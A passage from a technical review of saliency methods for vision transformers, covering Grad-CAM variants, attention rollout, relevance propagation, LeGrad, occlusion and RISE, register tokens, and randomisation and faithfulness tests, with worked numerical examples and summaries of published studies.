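| Bottom right | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.6 |

For the top-left patch, the class-token weights give 1 × 2 − 0.5 × 0 = 2. The patch-average weights give −0.2 × 2 + 0.6 × 0 = −0.4, which Grad-CAM sets to 0. Switching to the patch-average weights therefore moves the brightest patch from the top left to the bottom left, although the image, model, class and features are the same. If the top-left patch contained a dog and the bottom-left patch contained grass, the first map would seem to show that the model recognises dogs, and the second that it relies on the background.

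Averaging can also hide how individual patches affect the score. Suppose the gradients at the four patches, in the order of the table, are (0.2, 0.2), (−0.4, 0.6), (−0.4, 1) and (−0.2, 0.6), which average to (−0.2, 0.6). Raising the first feature in the top-left patch would raise the score a little, but the gradients at the other patches make that feature's average gradient negative, so the top-left patch gets no heat.

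Some variants skip the average and multiply each feature by its own gradient. In this example they would give the patches 0.4, 0.2, 2 and 0.6, so the top-left patch would regain some heat. *Advanced AI explainability for PyTorch*, the guide to the widely used grad-cam software package, lists this method as HiResCAM, along with more than a dozen other methods related to Grad-CAM.

All three maps are correct applications of their formulas, so the arithmetic alone can't show which of them is most faithful.

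### Why the last patch tokens receive no gradient

In a standard ViT, the final linear step uses only the class token, and attention is the only operation that moves information between tokens. After the attention step in the last layer, the patch tokens can no longer affect the class score, so the gradient of the score with respect to them is exactly zero.

This is true of the patch tokens at F4, F5 and F6 in the last layer, and of the head outputs at those tokens in F3. The patch-average weights are then all zero, so the map is blank.

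F1 in the last layer avoids the problem because it comes before the last attention step, where the class token can still take in information from the patch tokens. A change to a patch token at F1 can therefore affect the score. Both grad-cam and MMPretrain give this location for ViTs, grad-cam as a common choice and MMPretrain with a warning not to use the output of the last layer. Nishankar and colleagues also used F1 in the last layer for ViT-B/16. They explain that they chose it because the final patch grid receives no gradient, and they did not search for a layer that gave better results.

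Class-token weighting also avoids a blank map, because the gradient at the class token is not zero at F6 in the last layer, and so neither are the weights. The map then shows how strongly each patch token contains the features that would raise the score if they were in the class token. It might locate a dog quite well if the patches showing the dog have dog-like features. But the score does not depend on any of the patch tokens at F6 in the last layer, so the map can't show which of them it depended on.

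The problem does not arise in vision transformers that classify from the average of their patch tokens, because each patch then has a direct path to the score. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) notes that the older CAM calculation works on these models without retraining or changes to the architecture, and includes maps for Swin. As in the convolutional case, the patches' contributions add up to the class score, although attention has already mixed content between the tokens.

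Researchers disagree about which layer is standard. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) takes the Grad-CAM features from "layernorm_after", a normalisation layer in the last block, and describes using a normalisation layer in that block as common practice. Nishankar and colleagues describe F1 as the standard recipe. The "layernorm_after" features come after the last attention step, while F1 uses features from before it. If the classifier reads only the class token, the patch tokens have zero gradient at "layernorm_after" but usually not at F1.

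In *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020), Chefer, Gur and Wolf dealt with the zero gradients by using the class token's attention weights in the last layer instead of token features. These weights affect the score, so their gradients need not be zero. According to the paper's appendix, they removed the class token's weight for itself and treated each head as one channel. For ViT-B/16, this version of Grad-CAM combines 12 attention maps instead of 768 token features. They call it "the best way we found" to apply Grad-CAM and do not derive it from the original formula.

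They used this version as a baseline for their own new method. When they compared maps with the outlines of objects, Grad-CAM classified 64.44% of pixels correctly as object or background. Attention rollout, which combines attention across layers without using the class score, classified 73.54% correctly. Nishankar and colleagues found the opposite order with their version of Grad-CAM, whose brightest point fell inside the box around the object in 93% of images, compared with 64% for attention rollout.

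Both studies used ViT-Base with 16-pixel patches. They used different photographs and measures, so the choice of features may not explain the whole reversal. But "Grad-CAM" refers to a different computation in each study, so the poor result in one is weak evidence about the version in the other.

### Maps for individual words

Some vision-language models, which process both images and text, use cross-attention, in which text tokens (words or parts of words) supply the queries and image patches supply the keys and values. Each row of the attention weights corresponds to a token and each column to a patch, so Grad-CAM can produce a separate map for each word.

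In this kind of layer, only two of the six locations have a grid of patches: the normalised image tokens that enter the attention step, and the attention weights. Every later location has one entry per text token, so it can't form a picture.

For vision-language models, the number to differentiate is often a score for how well the text matches the image. Wall and colleagues made maps from this score for one such model, BLIP, using the caption "A dog on a white bed". The maps changed with the word and the layer. In late layers, the maps for ordinary words became diffuse or disappeared as their gradients approached zero. This resembles the problem with patch tokens, because BLIP computes its matching score from a special token at the start of the text.

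Many researchers average such maps over all the words. Wall and colleagues describe one method whose designers object to this averaging because it gives the words that identify the object no more weight than the rest. Unlike an image classifier's map for the class "dog", a cross-attention map for the word "dog" shows which patches contributed to the match between a picture and a sentence, so changing the rest of the sentence could change the map.

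### How papers report their choices

Wall and colleagues wanted to find out how often researchers explain what they mean by Grad-CAM on a vision transformer. On 17 April 2026 they searched Google Scholar for papers from 2021 onwards that mentioned both Grad-CAM and vision transformers. They kept those available from the open-access archive of the main computer vision conferences, the proceedings of the machine learning conference NeurIPS, or the journal *IEEE Access*. This left about 550 candidates.

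They then checked by hand which of these papers had applied Grad-CAM, or a closely related method, to a model that relied at least partly on tokens. They also added earlier papers that the selected ones had clearly relied on for a method. They read all 175 papers in the final set.

| What the paper cites or explains | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only methods designed for convolutional networks | 101 | 58% |
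| Its own adaptation to transformers, or the earlier one it follows | 26 | 15% |
| An earlier adaptation, without stating that it follows it | 18 | 10% |
| Only the grad-cam software | 17 | 10% |
| No source for Grad-CAM | 13 | 7% |

Of the 26 papers in the second row, 13 each used their own adaptation, and the other 13 each reused one of these. Eight of those 13 reused the same method, which was developed for a vision-language model. Nine of the 13 adaptations were not reused in the set.

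Besides using different layers, the adaptations use different quantities from the model. Seven use attention weights and six use token features. Some of the attention-based methods multiply each attention weight by its own gradient, without the averaging step in the original formula. A method for classifying lung nodules averages the gradients over the features of each token, which gives one weight per patch instead of one per feature. Five of the 13 papers don't specify exactly where in the model their features come from, even though this is the best-documented group in the review.

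The figure of 101 papers is good evidence that most authors treat the move to transformers as needing no explanation, but weaker evidence that nobody could reproduce their maps, because a paper might cite only the original method yet provide code that specifies every choice. Wall and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that readers should be able to learn the method from the paper or from a source it cites.

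They also acknowledge that sorting the papers required judgement, and they seem to have been too strict in at least one case. They list the treatment of heads among the details Chefer and colleagues leave unclear, but the appendix to the 2020 version specifies it. The search also left out most specialist medical journals, so the percentages may not apply to papers that use Grad-CAM to support claims about clinical models.

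The effect of a missing detail depends on how a paper uses the map. Of the papers, 135 used Grad-CAM only for illustration. Another 23 used it as part of a larger system, for example to estimate where an object was before a second step outlined it. The remaining 17 used it for measurement or evaluation. An unexplained choice in an illustration could mislead a reader about one figure, but in the other 40 papers it could also affect the results.

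### The freedom to choose a map

Wall and colleagues estimate that a single ViT-B/16 allows well over 100 plausible maps for the same image and class. The six locations with two weightings each give 12 maps per layer, and the class token's raw attention adds one more, for a total of 156 over 12 layers. Some of these are blank or nearly blank, and raw attention is not really a form of Grad-CAM, so fewer than 156 are useful. But the count leaves out other choices, such as whether to differentiate the score or the probability and how to combine the heads.

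For a photograph of a soft-coated wheaten terrier that the model had labelled correctly, the maps differed across these options. Some highlighted the dog, others highlighted its surroundings, and some looked almost like a negative, with heat everywhere except on the dog. Intermediate layers often gave more convincing maps than the last layer.

Wall and colleagues describe this single photograph as an illustration, not a benchmark. It shows that the choices can change what a viewer would conclude, but not how often they do. Many users probably keep their software's default settings, which narrows the range. But using a default only makes maps consistent with one another, and is no reason to think the resulting map is the most faithful one.

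An author who tries several settings can pick the map that looks best, perhaps without thinking of this as a decision that needs reporting. The review offers no evidence that particular authors did this, but readers couldn't tell if they had. This selection would make the published maps look more sensible than a typical map from the same model. A reader who then judged the model sound because its maps looked good would be relying partly on the author's taste.

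The grad-cam software makes it easy to adjust a map's appearance. Its guide suggests averaging the maps from several layers when a user is unsure which will perform best. It also offers two kinds of smoothing to make maps "nice looking" and fit objects better. One combines the maps from six versions of the image, some of them flipped or with altered brightness, which tends to centre the highlighted area on the object. The other keeps only the main pattern in the weighted features, treating the rest as noise.

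Both kinds of smoothing can increase human agreement without changing the model. The package also includes tests that remove parts of the image and record how the score changes. These tests would be a better basis for choosing settings than human agreement.

### What a paper needs to report

Wall and colleagues recommend that authors who use Grad-CAM on a vision transformer report:

- the layer, and which features within it they used
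- the number they differentiated, and whether they took it before or after the softmax
- what they did with the class token and any other token that does not represent a patch
- how they combined gradients, features and heads, and words if the model uses text
- how they turned the result back into an image

A paper can describe how it computed a Grad-CAM map in a few lines. For example, an author could write, "We took the tokens after the first normalisation in layer 12 of ViT-B/16 and averaged the gradient of the predicted class's raw score over the 196 patch tokens. We removed the class token, summed the weighted features, set negative values to zero, enlarged the 14 by 14 grid by bilinear interpolation and rescaled it to run from 0 to 1." Another researcher with the same trained model and photograph could then reproduce the map. An author who smoothed the map, or chose the layer after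 looking at several, would need to say so.

Authors short of space can cite an earlier paper that specifies the whole procedure, as long as they state that they followed it and mention any changes. Wall and colleagues do not consider citing the original Grad-CAM paper sufficient, because its formula does not specify what to use as feature maps in a transformer. They also want authors to interpret the map according to how it was computed. For instance, an author who used attention weights should not describe the map as showing which patch features supported the class.

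These recommendations concern whether a map is reproducible, not whether it is faithful. Wall and colleagues did not test any of the variants for faithfulness, and they did not rank the six locations or the two weightings. They point out that a fully specified method could still produce poor explanations.

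## Attention rollout, relevance propagation and occlusion

The main alternatives to Grad-CAM on vision transformers are attention rollout, occlusion and relevance propagation, which passes the class score back through the whole model. Each method relies on a different assumption, and its maps can mislead when that assumption fails.

### Attention rollout

By the last layer, a patch token contains content from many patches, so the class token's attention to it partly reflects those other patches. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed rollout to trace attention back to the original tokens. They tested it on text, using a six-layer transformer that predicted whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. For 2,000 sentences, they replaced each word in turn with a placeholder and recorded how much the prediction changed. The average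 rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for the class token's raw attention in the last layer and 0.71 for rollout. The advantage was much smaller on a model that classified the sentiment of sentences. For that model they compared the scores with gradients instead, and the correlations were 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout.

Rollout has four steps:

1. In each layer, average the attention weights over the heads. This gives a matrix W, with a row for each token that receives content and a column for each token that supplies it.
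2. Mix W with the identity matrix I, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere: A = 0.5W + 0.5I. The identity matrix represents the residual connection, through which each token keeps what it already held.
3. Multiply the matrices from the last layer back to the first: R = A_L × … × A₂ × A₁.
4. Take the class token's row of R, remove its entry for itself, and arrange the other entries on the patch grid.

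Suppose a two-layer model has three tokens: the class token, a patch showing a dog and a patch showing grass. In layer 1, every token gives a weight of 0.2 to the class token, 0.2 to the dog and 0.6 to the grass. In layer 2, the class token gives 0.2 to itself, 0.6 to the dog and 0.2 to the grass. Averaging these layer 2 weights with the class token's row of the identity matrix, (1, 0, 0), gives (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). Rollout multiplies each of these weights by the corresponding token's mixture after layer 1.

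| Token supplying the content in layer 2 | Weight | Its mixture after layer 1 (class, dog, grass) | Weight × mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class token | 0.6 | (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) | (0.36, 0.06, 0.18) |
| Dog patch | 0.3 | (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) | (0.03, 0.18, 0.09) |
| Grass patch | 0.1 | (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) | (0.01, 0.01, 0.08) |
| Total | 1.0 | | (0.40, 0.25, 0.35) |

The raw attention in layer 2 is three times as high for the dog as for the grass, but rollout gives the grass 0.35 and the dog 0.25. This is because rollout also includes layer 1, where the class token and the dog's token both took in a lot of content from the grass.

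The result depends on the assumption that tokens keep half their content and receive the other half. If they kept nine-tenths, the dog and the grass would almost tie, at 0.074 and 0.078. The real proportion can vary between tokens and layers, but rollout uses the same one throughout. Some papers, such as *GMAR* (2025), which describes a gradient-driven variant, write the mixing step as W + I without halving. This multiplies the map by a constant, so it makes no difference once the map is rescaled for display.

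For any given photograph, a rollout map is the same for every class, so the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" would be identical. Rollout uses only the attention weights, which the model computes before the final linear step turns the class token into class scores. A rollout map can at most show which patches supplied content to the class token, not which of them favoured the label.

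Rollout also leaves out most of the computation inside each layer. A head may give a patch token a weight of 0.6 and still take almost nothing from it if the token's value vector is close to zero. Rollout ignores these values and the two-layer network that processes each token after attention, which can amplify or remove features. Chefer and colleagues add in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* that rollout does not distinguish content that raised the class score from content that lowered it, so two patches whose effects cancel out can both look important.

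There is still a case for using rollout. Jia and colleagues chose it for their vision transformer because attention matrices govern how content reaches the class token, so the method stays close to the model's own operations. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) more cautiously interprets rollout as describing how content moves through attention, not how the tokens change. Abnar and Zuidema also urged caution because rollout relies on many simplifying assumptions. They tested it only on language models, but Dosovitskiy and colleagues soon used it for the attention maps in the original vision transformer paper.

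### Relevance propagation and the conservation rule

Relevance propagation starts from the score for one class and works backwards. At each step, it divides the relevance of a neuron among the neuron's inputs in proportion to what they contributed. Suppose two inputs contribute 6 and 4 to a neuron whose total is 10, and the neuron has a relevance of 5. The inputs then receive 3 and 2. For a layer with inputs xᵢ, weights wⱼᵢ and outputs zⱼ, the basic rule is:

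Rᵢ = Σⱼ (wⱼᵢ xᵢ / zⱼ) Rⱼ

The relevance in each layer should add up to the same total, a property known as conservation. If conservation holds all the way to the image, the map divides the class score among the patches or pixels. This makes its numbers easier to interpret than those of Grad-CAM or rollout.

However, conserving relevance does not guarantee that it is divided sensibly. Suppose a residual connection adds 100 and −99, and the result, 1, has a relevance of 1. The basic rule assigns 100 to one input and −99 to the other, which still total 1 but would dominate the map. Chefer and colleagues found that residual connections in transformers cause this kind of instability. They also proved that the standard rule does not generally conserve relevance when a model multiplies two computed quantities, as attention does with weights and values.

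Some early versions of relevance propagation for transformers avoided the difficult parts of the model. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that they did not pass relevance through the two-layer networks.

### Combining relevance, gradients and attention

Chefer and colleagues' method keeps rollout's matrix multiplication but replaces the attention weights with numbers that depend on the class. It first gives the chosen class a relevance of 1 and every other class 0, then passes this relevance back through the model, keeping only positive contributions in the linear layers. At residual connections and matrix products, it rescales the relevance so that the total stays at 1 and neither input can receive a huge share.

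For every attention weight, the method then has a relevance, R, and a gradient of the class score, G. It multiplies the two, sets negative results to zero, averages over the heads and adds the identity matrix:

A = I + mean over heads of max(0, G × R)

The remaining steps are the same as in rollout. A link between two tokens now counts only if it carried relevance and strengthening it would have raised the class score. For photographs with two kinds of animal, such as a dog and a cat, the method gave a different map for each animal. Standard relevance propagation gave nearly the same map for both, even though it starts from a single class score.

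Much of the benefit seems to come from the last layer. When Chefer and colleagues compared the maps with object outlines, the full method classified 79.70% of pixels correctly, and a version that used only the last layer classified 78.32% correctly. Combining the layers therefore added little to how well the maps located objects, but this comparison doesn't show whether the other layers matter to the model's answer.

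The values in the final map also can't be read as shares of the class score, which conservation was supposed to allow. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) point out in *AttnLRP* that multiplying relevance by the gradient produces something closer to squared relevance. A later version by Chefer and colleagues drops relevance and multiplies each attention weight by its gradient. Both versions discard negative values, so neither can show evidence against a class.

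### What AttnLRP changes

Achtibat and colleagues went back to dividing up the score and derived new rules for the operations in a transformer that the standard ones handle badly. The hardest case is the softmax, which turns the scores between queries and keys into attention weights. Even if all N scores are zero, the softmax gives every token a weight of 1/N, and none of the scores is responsible for that. AttnLRP therefore assigns part of the relevance to a bias, a constant that belongs to no input. If xᵢ is a score, sᵢ is the resulting attention weight and Rⱼ is the relevance of weight j, the relevance of the score is:

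xᵢ (Rᵢ − sᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ)

For example, the softmax turns the scores 1 and 0 into weights of about 0.73 and 0.27. If the first weight has a relevance of 1 and the second has a relevance of 0, the first score receives 1 × (1 − 0.73) = 0.27. The second score receives nothing, and the bias absorbs the other 0.73. Earlier methods assigned all the relevance to the scores, which could produce extreme values.

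Attention then multiplies each weight by a value. The product would be zero if either factor were zero, so AttnLRP assigns half of the relevance to each. The value's half traces back to the content of the source token, which rollout leaves out. The other half passes through the softmax to the queries and keys. AttnLRP also carries relevance through the two-layer networks, and it treats the rescaling in normalisation as a fixed multiplication, because otherwise a bias would absorb almost all of the relevance.

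On vision transformers, these rules alone give noisy maps. Achtibat and colleagues reduce the noise with a different rule for linear layers, which gives extra weight to positive contributions by an amount set by a parameter, γ. In their tests on ViT-B/16, adding this rule to an older method brought it almost level with AttnLRP, so the treatment of the softmax explains little of the improvement on images. They acknowledge that AttnLRP needs a well-chosen γ to be accurate on vision transformers. Users therefore still have to choose between several possible maps, as with Grad-CAM.

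Even with these rules, relevance may not be fully conserved, because according to *Revisiting LRP*, existing methods for transformers overlook the code for each token's position. Relevance propagation is also harder to program than rollout, because every operation in the model needs its own rule. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) tries to make this easier by applying rules to the record of basic operations that deep learning software already keeps for computing gradients, so users don't need to rewrite the method for each architecture.

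### LeGrad

Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2024), in *LeGrad*, use the gradients of the attention weights as the map, without multiplying them by attention or relevance. The method computes a separate class score at every layer by averaging that layer's tokens and applying the model's final classifier to the average. If s is this score and A(h, i, j) is the weight that token i gives to token j in head h, patch j receives:

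mean over h and i of max(0, ∂s/∂A(h, i, j))

LeGrad averages these values over the layers, removes the class token and rescales the result. It is fast because it adds layers instead of multiplying matrices. Bousselham and colleagues processed 96 images per second with it on ViT-B/16, compared with 108 for Grad-CAM, 21 for the later method by Chefer and colleagues and 4 for relevance propagation.

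The gradient shows the effect of strengthening a link, not how strong the link is. If the class token gives one patch a weight of 0.01 with a gradient of 5, and another a weight of 0.6 with a gradient of 1, LeGrad scores them 5 and 1. Multiplying weight by gradient would give 0.05 and 0.6, which reverses the order. LeGrad can therefore highlight a patch that would have supported the label if it had received more attention, but that contributed very little. Rollout has the opposite weakness, because it measures how strong a link is but not whether it helped.

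LeGrad also assumes that the final classifier gives meaningful scores when applied to the average token of an early or middle layer, although a standard ViT never classifies from such an average. The assumption may be reasonable for late layers, whose tokens are closer to their final form. In a test that removed the lowest-scoring regions first, LeGrad performed best on ViT-B/16 when it used only a few layers, while larger models benefited from more.

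LeGrad can be adapted to models without a class token, such as SigLIP, which matches images with text. SigLIP collects information from the patches through an extra attention step at the end. For such models, LeGrad applies this step to each layer's tokens and takes the gradients of the step's attention weights.

### Occlusion and RISE

To make an occlusion map, the user slides a patch across the image and records how far the class score falls at each position. This assumes that the model's output for a partly covered image shows how it used the covered region in the original.

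Covering one region at a time can miss evidence that appears twice. Suppose a model gives "bicycle" a probability of 0.9 if at least one of two wheels is visible and 0.1 if neither is. Covering either wheel alone leaves the probability at 0.9, so occlusion marks neither as important.

*RISE* addresses this by covering random combinations of regions. Each mask starts as a 7 by 7 grid in which every cell has an equal chance of staying visible or being covered. Bilinear interpolation enlarges the grid to the size of the image, which softens its edges, and a random shift moves it by a few pixels. The model then runs on the image multiplied by the mask. For N masks, the score for a pixel p is:

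S(p) = (1 / (N × m)) Σₙ f(image × Mₙ) Mₙ(p)

Here f is the probability of the class, Mₙ(p) is the brightness that mask n leaves at pixel p, and m is the average brightness of the masks. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes the score more simply as the model's average output when that pixel is visible, ignoring the masks' soft edges.

In the bicycle example, the four combinations of visible and covered wheels give probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. Each wheel scores 0.9, because the model always gives 0.9 when that wheel is visible. A patch of sky that has no effect scores 0.7, the average of all four. RISE therefore highlights both wheels. Because an irrelevant region does not score zero, the colours only make sense in comparison with the rest of the map.

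Occlusion requires many model runs. Covering the patches of ViT-B/16 one at a time takes 196 runs, plus one for the original image. The RISE paper compares its method with a sliding square 64 pixels wide that moves 8 pixels at a time. On a 224 by 224 image, this takes 441 runs if the square stays inside the frame. RISE used 4,000 masks for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50, another convolutional network, and some of its maps were still noisy because the masks were a random sample. Rollout needs one run, and gradient methods need one run and a backward pass.

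The result also depends on what replaces the covered region. RISE sets pixels to zero, but a user could choose grey, noise or a blurred copy of the image. Every filler adds information as well as removing it. On a chest X-ray, air looks black and dense tissue looks white, so a black square may resemble healthy lung and a white one may resemble disease. The change in the score would then partly reflect what the square added. "Zero" is also ambiguous, because it means black in the original image but an average colour after the usual step of subtracting the mean from every pixel.

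*RISE* describes a similar problem with shapes. A classifier may call an oval part of a photograph a balloon if it appears on a plain background. Blurring avoids sharp edges, but a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred area from its surroundings, so the score may hardly change even if the area mattered. These examples don't measure how much each filler or colour changes a map. A user can check by making the map with two or three fillers and seeing whether the same regions stand out.

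### Bright spots in empty background

Another problem with methods that read attention is that, in many vision transformers, their maps often contain a few very bright spots on blank sky or a plain wall. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) traced these spots to patch tokens whose vectors have an unusually large norm, or length. The paper mainly studied the largest version of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on unlabelled images. Most of its patch tokens had norms below 100, but 2.37% had norms above 150. These high-norm tokens began to stand out around layer 15 of 40, in patches that looked much like their neighbours.

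Darcet and colleagues trained simple classifiers on single tokens to find out what the tokens contained. The classifiers identified a patch's position 41.7% of the time from an ordinary patch token and 22.8% of the time from a high-norm token. But they named the type of aircraft in a photograph with 79.1% accuracy from a high-norm token and 17.1% from an ordinary one. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the model finds patches with little useful content, discards what their tokens held and reuses those tokens to store information about the whole image. If so, a bright spot on the sky can mean that the class token collected information about the aircraft from a token that originally represented that patch of sky.

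To remedy this, Darcet and colleagues added registers, extra tokens that belong to no patch and that the model discards at the end. Models trained with registers had no high-norm patch tokens, and their attention maps looked much cleaner. One register was enough to remove the visible spots, though the researchers used four. Accuracy on ImageNet stayed about the same or rose slightly.

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, found that fewer than ten neurons in one layer of OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, seemed to drive the spots. They could move the spots anywhere in the image by editing such neurons. Moving them into an added token outside the image cleaned the maps without retraining, and DINOv2's accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 86.3%. Switching the neurons off instead cut OpenCLIP's accuracy by about 20%, so the model needs the stored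 information, but it can be held outside the patches. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers with Self-Distilled Registers*, add registers to an existing model by training a copy of it to imitate the original.

*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments of Darcet and colleagues on more models. It confirmed the main results for the largest DINOv2, but it also found high-norm tokens in small models, which Darcet and colleagues had linked to large ones. In one version of DINOv2, bright spots in the attention map did not correspond to high-norm tokens, so removing such tokens may not clean every map. Swin also differed, because its high-norm tokens clustered in meaningful parts of the image.

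Researchers still disagree about the cause. Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, blame "lazy aggregation", in which a model trained only on whole-image labels learns to represent the image through irrelevant background patches. Baxevanakis and colleagues consider the question open. Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, suggest that high-norm tokens mostly hold texture and background, while registers hold more meaningful content. But they studied the small version of DINOv2, in which Baxevanakis and colleagues found no such artefacts, so the tokens they selected may not be the kind that causes bright spots.

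The most important question for reading a map is whether registers make it more faithful or only cleaner. Lappe and Giese (*Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, 2025) tested this on four sizes of DINOv2 with registers. They restricted the class token's attention in the last layer to either the patches or the registers and compared the result with the normal output. The patches alone reproduced the output almost perfectly in the two smaller models but not in the two larger ones. In the largest model, the registers reproduced it better than the patches did.

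An attention map shows only the patches, so in a large model it can leave out the main source of the answer. For one image with a clean map, Lappe and Giese found that what the class token took from the patches had a similarity of about −0.01 to the layer's full attention output, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 no relation. They chose this image as an example, and the gap was smaller in some others. But it shows that a map without distracting spots can still reveal very little about how the model formed its output. Registers may not remove all the spots in the largest models either. *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (2026) cites evidence from DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, that training at larger scales may require additional measures.

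### The methods compared

Rollout is difficult to apply to Swin because Swin has no class token, restricts attention to small windows and merges patches between stages, so its attention matrices can't simply be multiplied together. Occlusion and RISE avoid these problems because they need only the image and the model's output.

| Method | What it reads | Depends on the class? | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|
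| Grad-CAM | Features and gradients, usually from one layer | Yes | Convolutional networks; transformers after adaptation |
| Attention rollout | Attention weights from all layers | No | Transformers with a class token and attention across the whole image |
| Chefer and colleagues' method | Relevance and attention gradients from all layers | Yes | Transformers, with rules written for each component |
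| AttnLRP | Activations and learned weights throughout the model | Yes | Transformers, with a rule for every operation |
| LeGrad | Attention gradients from several or all layers | Yes | Vision transformers with a class token or a final attention step |
| Occlusion and RISE | The output for altered images | Yes | Any image classifier |

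## Whether the maps track what the model computes

Researchers test faithfulness mainly by changing the model or the image. In a randomisation test, they replace the model's learned parameters with random values and check whether the map changes. In a deletion test, they remove the highlighted regions and check whether the model's score falls faster than when they remove other regions. Both kinds of test have shown that some convincing maps were unfaithful. But the tests also have faults, and different versions can rank the same methods differently.

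### Replacing weights and labels with random ones

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two randomisation tests. The weight test replaces a trained network's weights with random ones and recomputes the map for the same image. One version randomises the layer nearest the output, then the layer below it as well, and so on until no learned weights remain. Another randomises one layer at a time and leaves the rest as trained, to find out which layers the map depends on. In a linear model, the gradient map consists of the weights themselves, so randomising them changes the map.

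In the label test, researchers train a second network of the same design on the same images, but with the labels shuffled. Adebayo and colleagues trained such networks until they matched the shuffled labels on more than 95% of the training images, which the networks could do only by memorising those images. On new images, the networks did no better than guessing. If a method gives similar maps for networks trained on correct and shuffled labels, its maps cannot explain how images relate to their correct labels.

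The tests covered Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits or small pictures of clothing. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps barely changed no matter how many layers were randomized. For a network trained on shuffled labels, guided backpropagation still marked most of a digit as positive evidence. Selvaraju and colleagues used Guided Grad-CAM in their studies with Mechanical Turk workers. Much of the fine detail in those maps might therefore have looked the same for an untrained network.

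Two other methods gave mixed results. "Gradient times input" multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. Integrated gradients does a similar multiplication, but first averages the gradient over a series of images between a blank one and the real one. After the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, a viewer could still make out the shape of a bird in these maps. But when the calculation distinguished positive from negative values, the rank correlation with the original maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Adebayo and colleagues explain that multiplying by the input puts the image's own structure into the map. The bird's shape can therefore come from the photograph even when the signs of the scores are meaningless.

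Whether Grad-CAM passed also depended on how the researchers compared maps. When they measured structural similarity, randomising the Inception network changed Grad-CAM's maps about as little as it changed the maps from the two methods that failed. This may be because Grad-CAM's maps are smooth blobs, which can look alike even when they come from unrelated computations.

None of the networks tested was a vision transformer. Grad-CAM is computed differently on a vision transformer, so Grad-CAM's pass does not automatically apply there. Attention rollout ignores the final linear layer, so randomising only that layer would make the model's labels meaningless but leave the rollout map unchanged.

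### Results that depend on the task

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that a method may fail a sanity check because of the test images rather than a flaw in the method. If a picture contains only a handwritten digit, an untrained network's output could depend on the digit too, so correct maps for the trained and untrained networks could look alike. Many ImageNet photographs have one large object in the centre, which could cause the same problem.

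They describe this as confounding. The task affects the network, through training, and also determines which images the researchers use to compare maps. To separate the effect of the network from that of the task, they propose averaging over several tasks:

effect for image x = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] × P(t | x)

Here S is the map, Mₜ is the network trained on task t, M′ is an untrained network, and P(t | x) is the probability that the image came from task t. The original weight test is a special case with only ordinary tasks.

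Yona and Greenfeld then designed tasks for which the correct maps of trained and untrained networks should differ:

- They deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognise which digits were incomplete.
- They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to pictures of digits. They trained one network to name the digit and another to name the addition, and both reached 99% accuracy.
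- They joined pairs of small ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, and always took the label from one group of five classes, which included espresso. A network fine-tuned on these pairs reached about 77% accuracy.

Guided backpropagation passed the test on all of these tasks. In the task with the espresso and the baboon, the fine-tuned network's map highlighted only the espresso, while the maps for an untrained network and for one without the fine-tuning highlighted both pictures.

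These results show that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned. The evidence is mainly example maps, and Yona and Greenfeld tested only guided backpropagation and plain gradients, so they provide no new evidence about Grad-CAM. The original failure still matters in practice because a guided backpropagation map of an ordinary photograph may not show whether the network has learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld also point out that both methods pass on well-chosen tasks, so the test may be too weak to help anyone choose between methods.

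### Heat on regions the network cannot use

Passing a randomisation test shows that a map depends on the model, but not that it describes the model correctly. For example, a method that used the network's weights to seed a random number generator and then drew random blobs would pass, because new weights would give new blobs.

Grad-CAM has a fault that these tests don't detect. It averages each feature's gradient over the whole grid, so it can put heat on positions that later layers don't use. Suppose the grid has two positions, top and bottom, and a feature has a value of 2 at both. Later layers use only the top, so the gradient is 1 at the top and 0 at the bottom. The average is 0.5, and Grad-CAM gives both positions 0.5 × 2 = 1, although nothing at the bottom can affect the score.

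In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau proved that Grad-CAM can highlight parts of an image that the model cannot use. They studied a network with random weights, consisting of one convolutional layer, a pooling step and one linear layer. They set to zero every weight connecting the lower half of the pooled grid to the output, so that this half could not affect the score. If the network has more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value is still above zero wherever the corresponding image patch is not completely black, including in the lower half.

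The proof applies only before training, so Taimeskhanov and colleagues also trained a version of VGG-16 on ImageNet. They permanently disconnected the bottom 9 of the 14 rows in its last grid of features. Convolutions carry information between neighbouring rows, so the remaining rows still held some content from lower in the picture. Only the bottom 54 of the image's 224 rows of pixels, or 24% of its area, had no effect on the output. The network still labelled 66.5% of images correctly, compared with 71.5% for a version with nothing disconnected.

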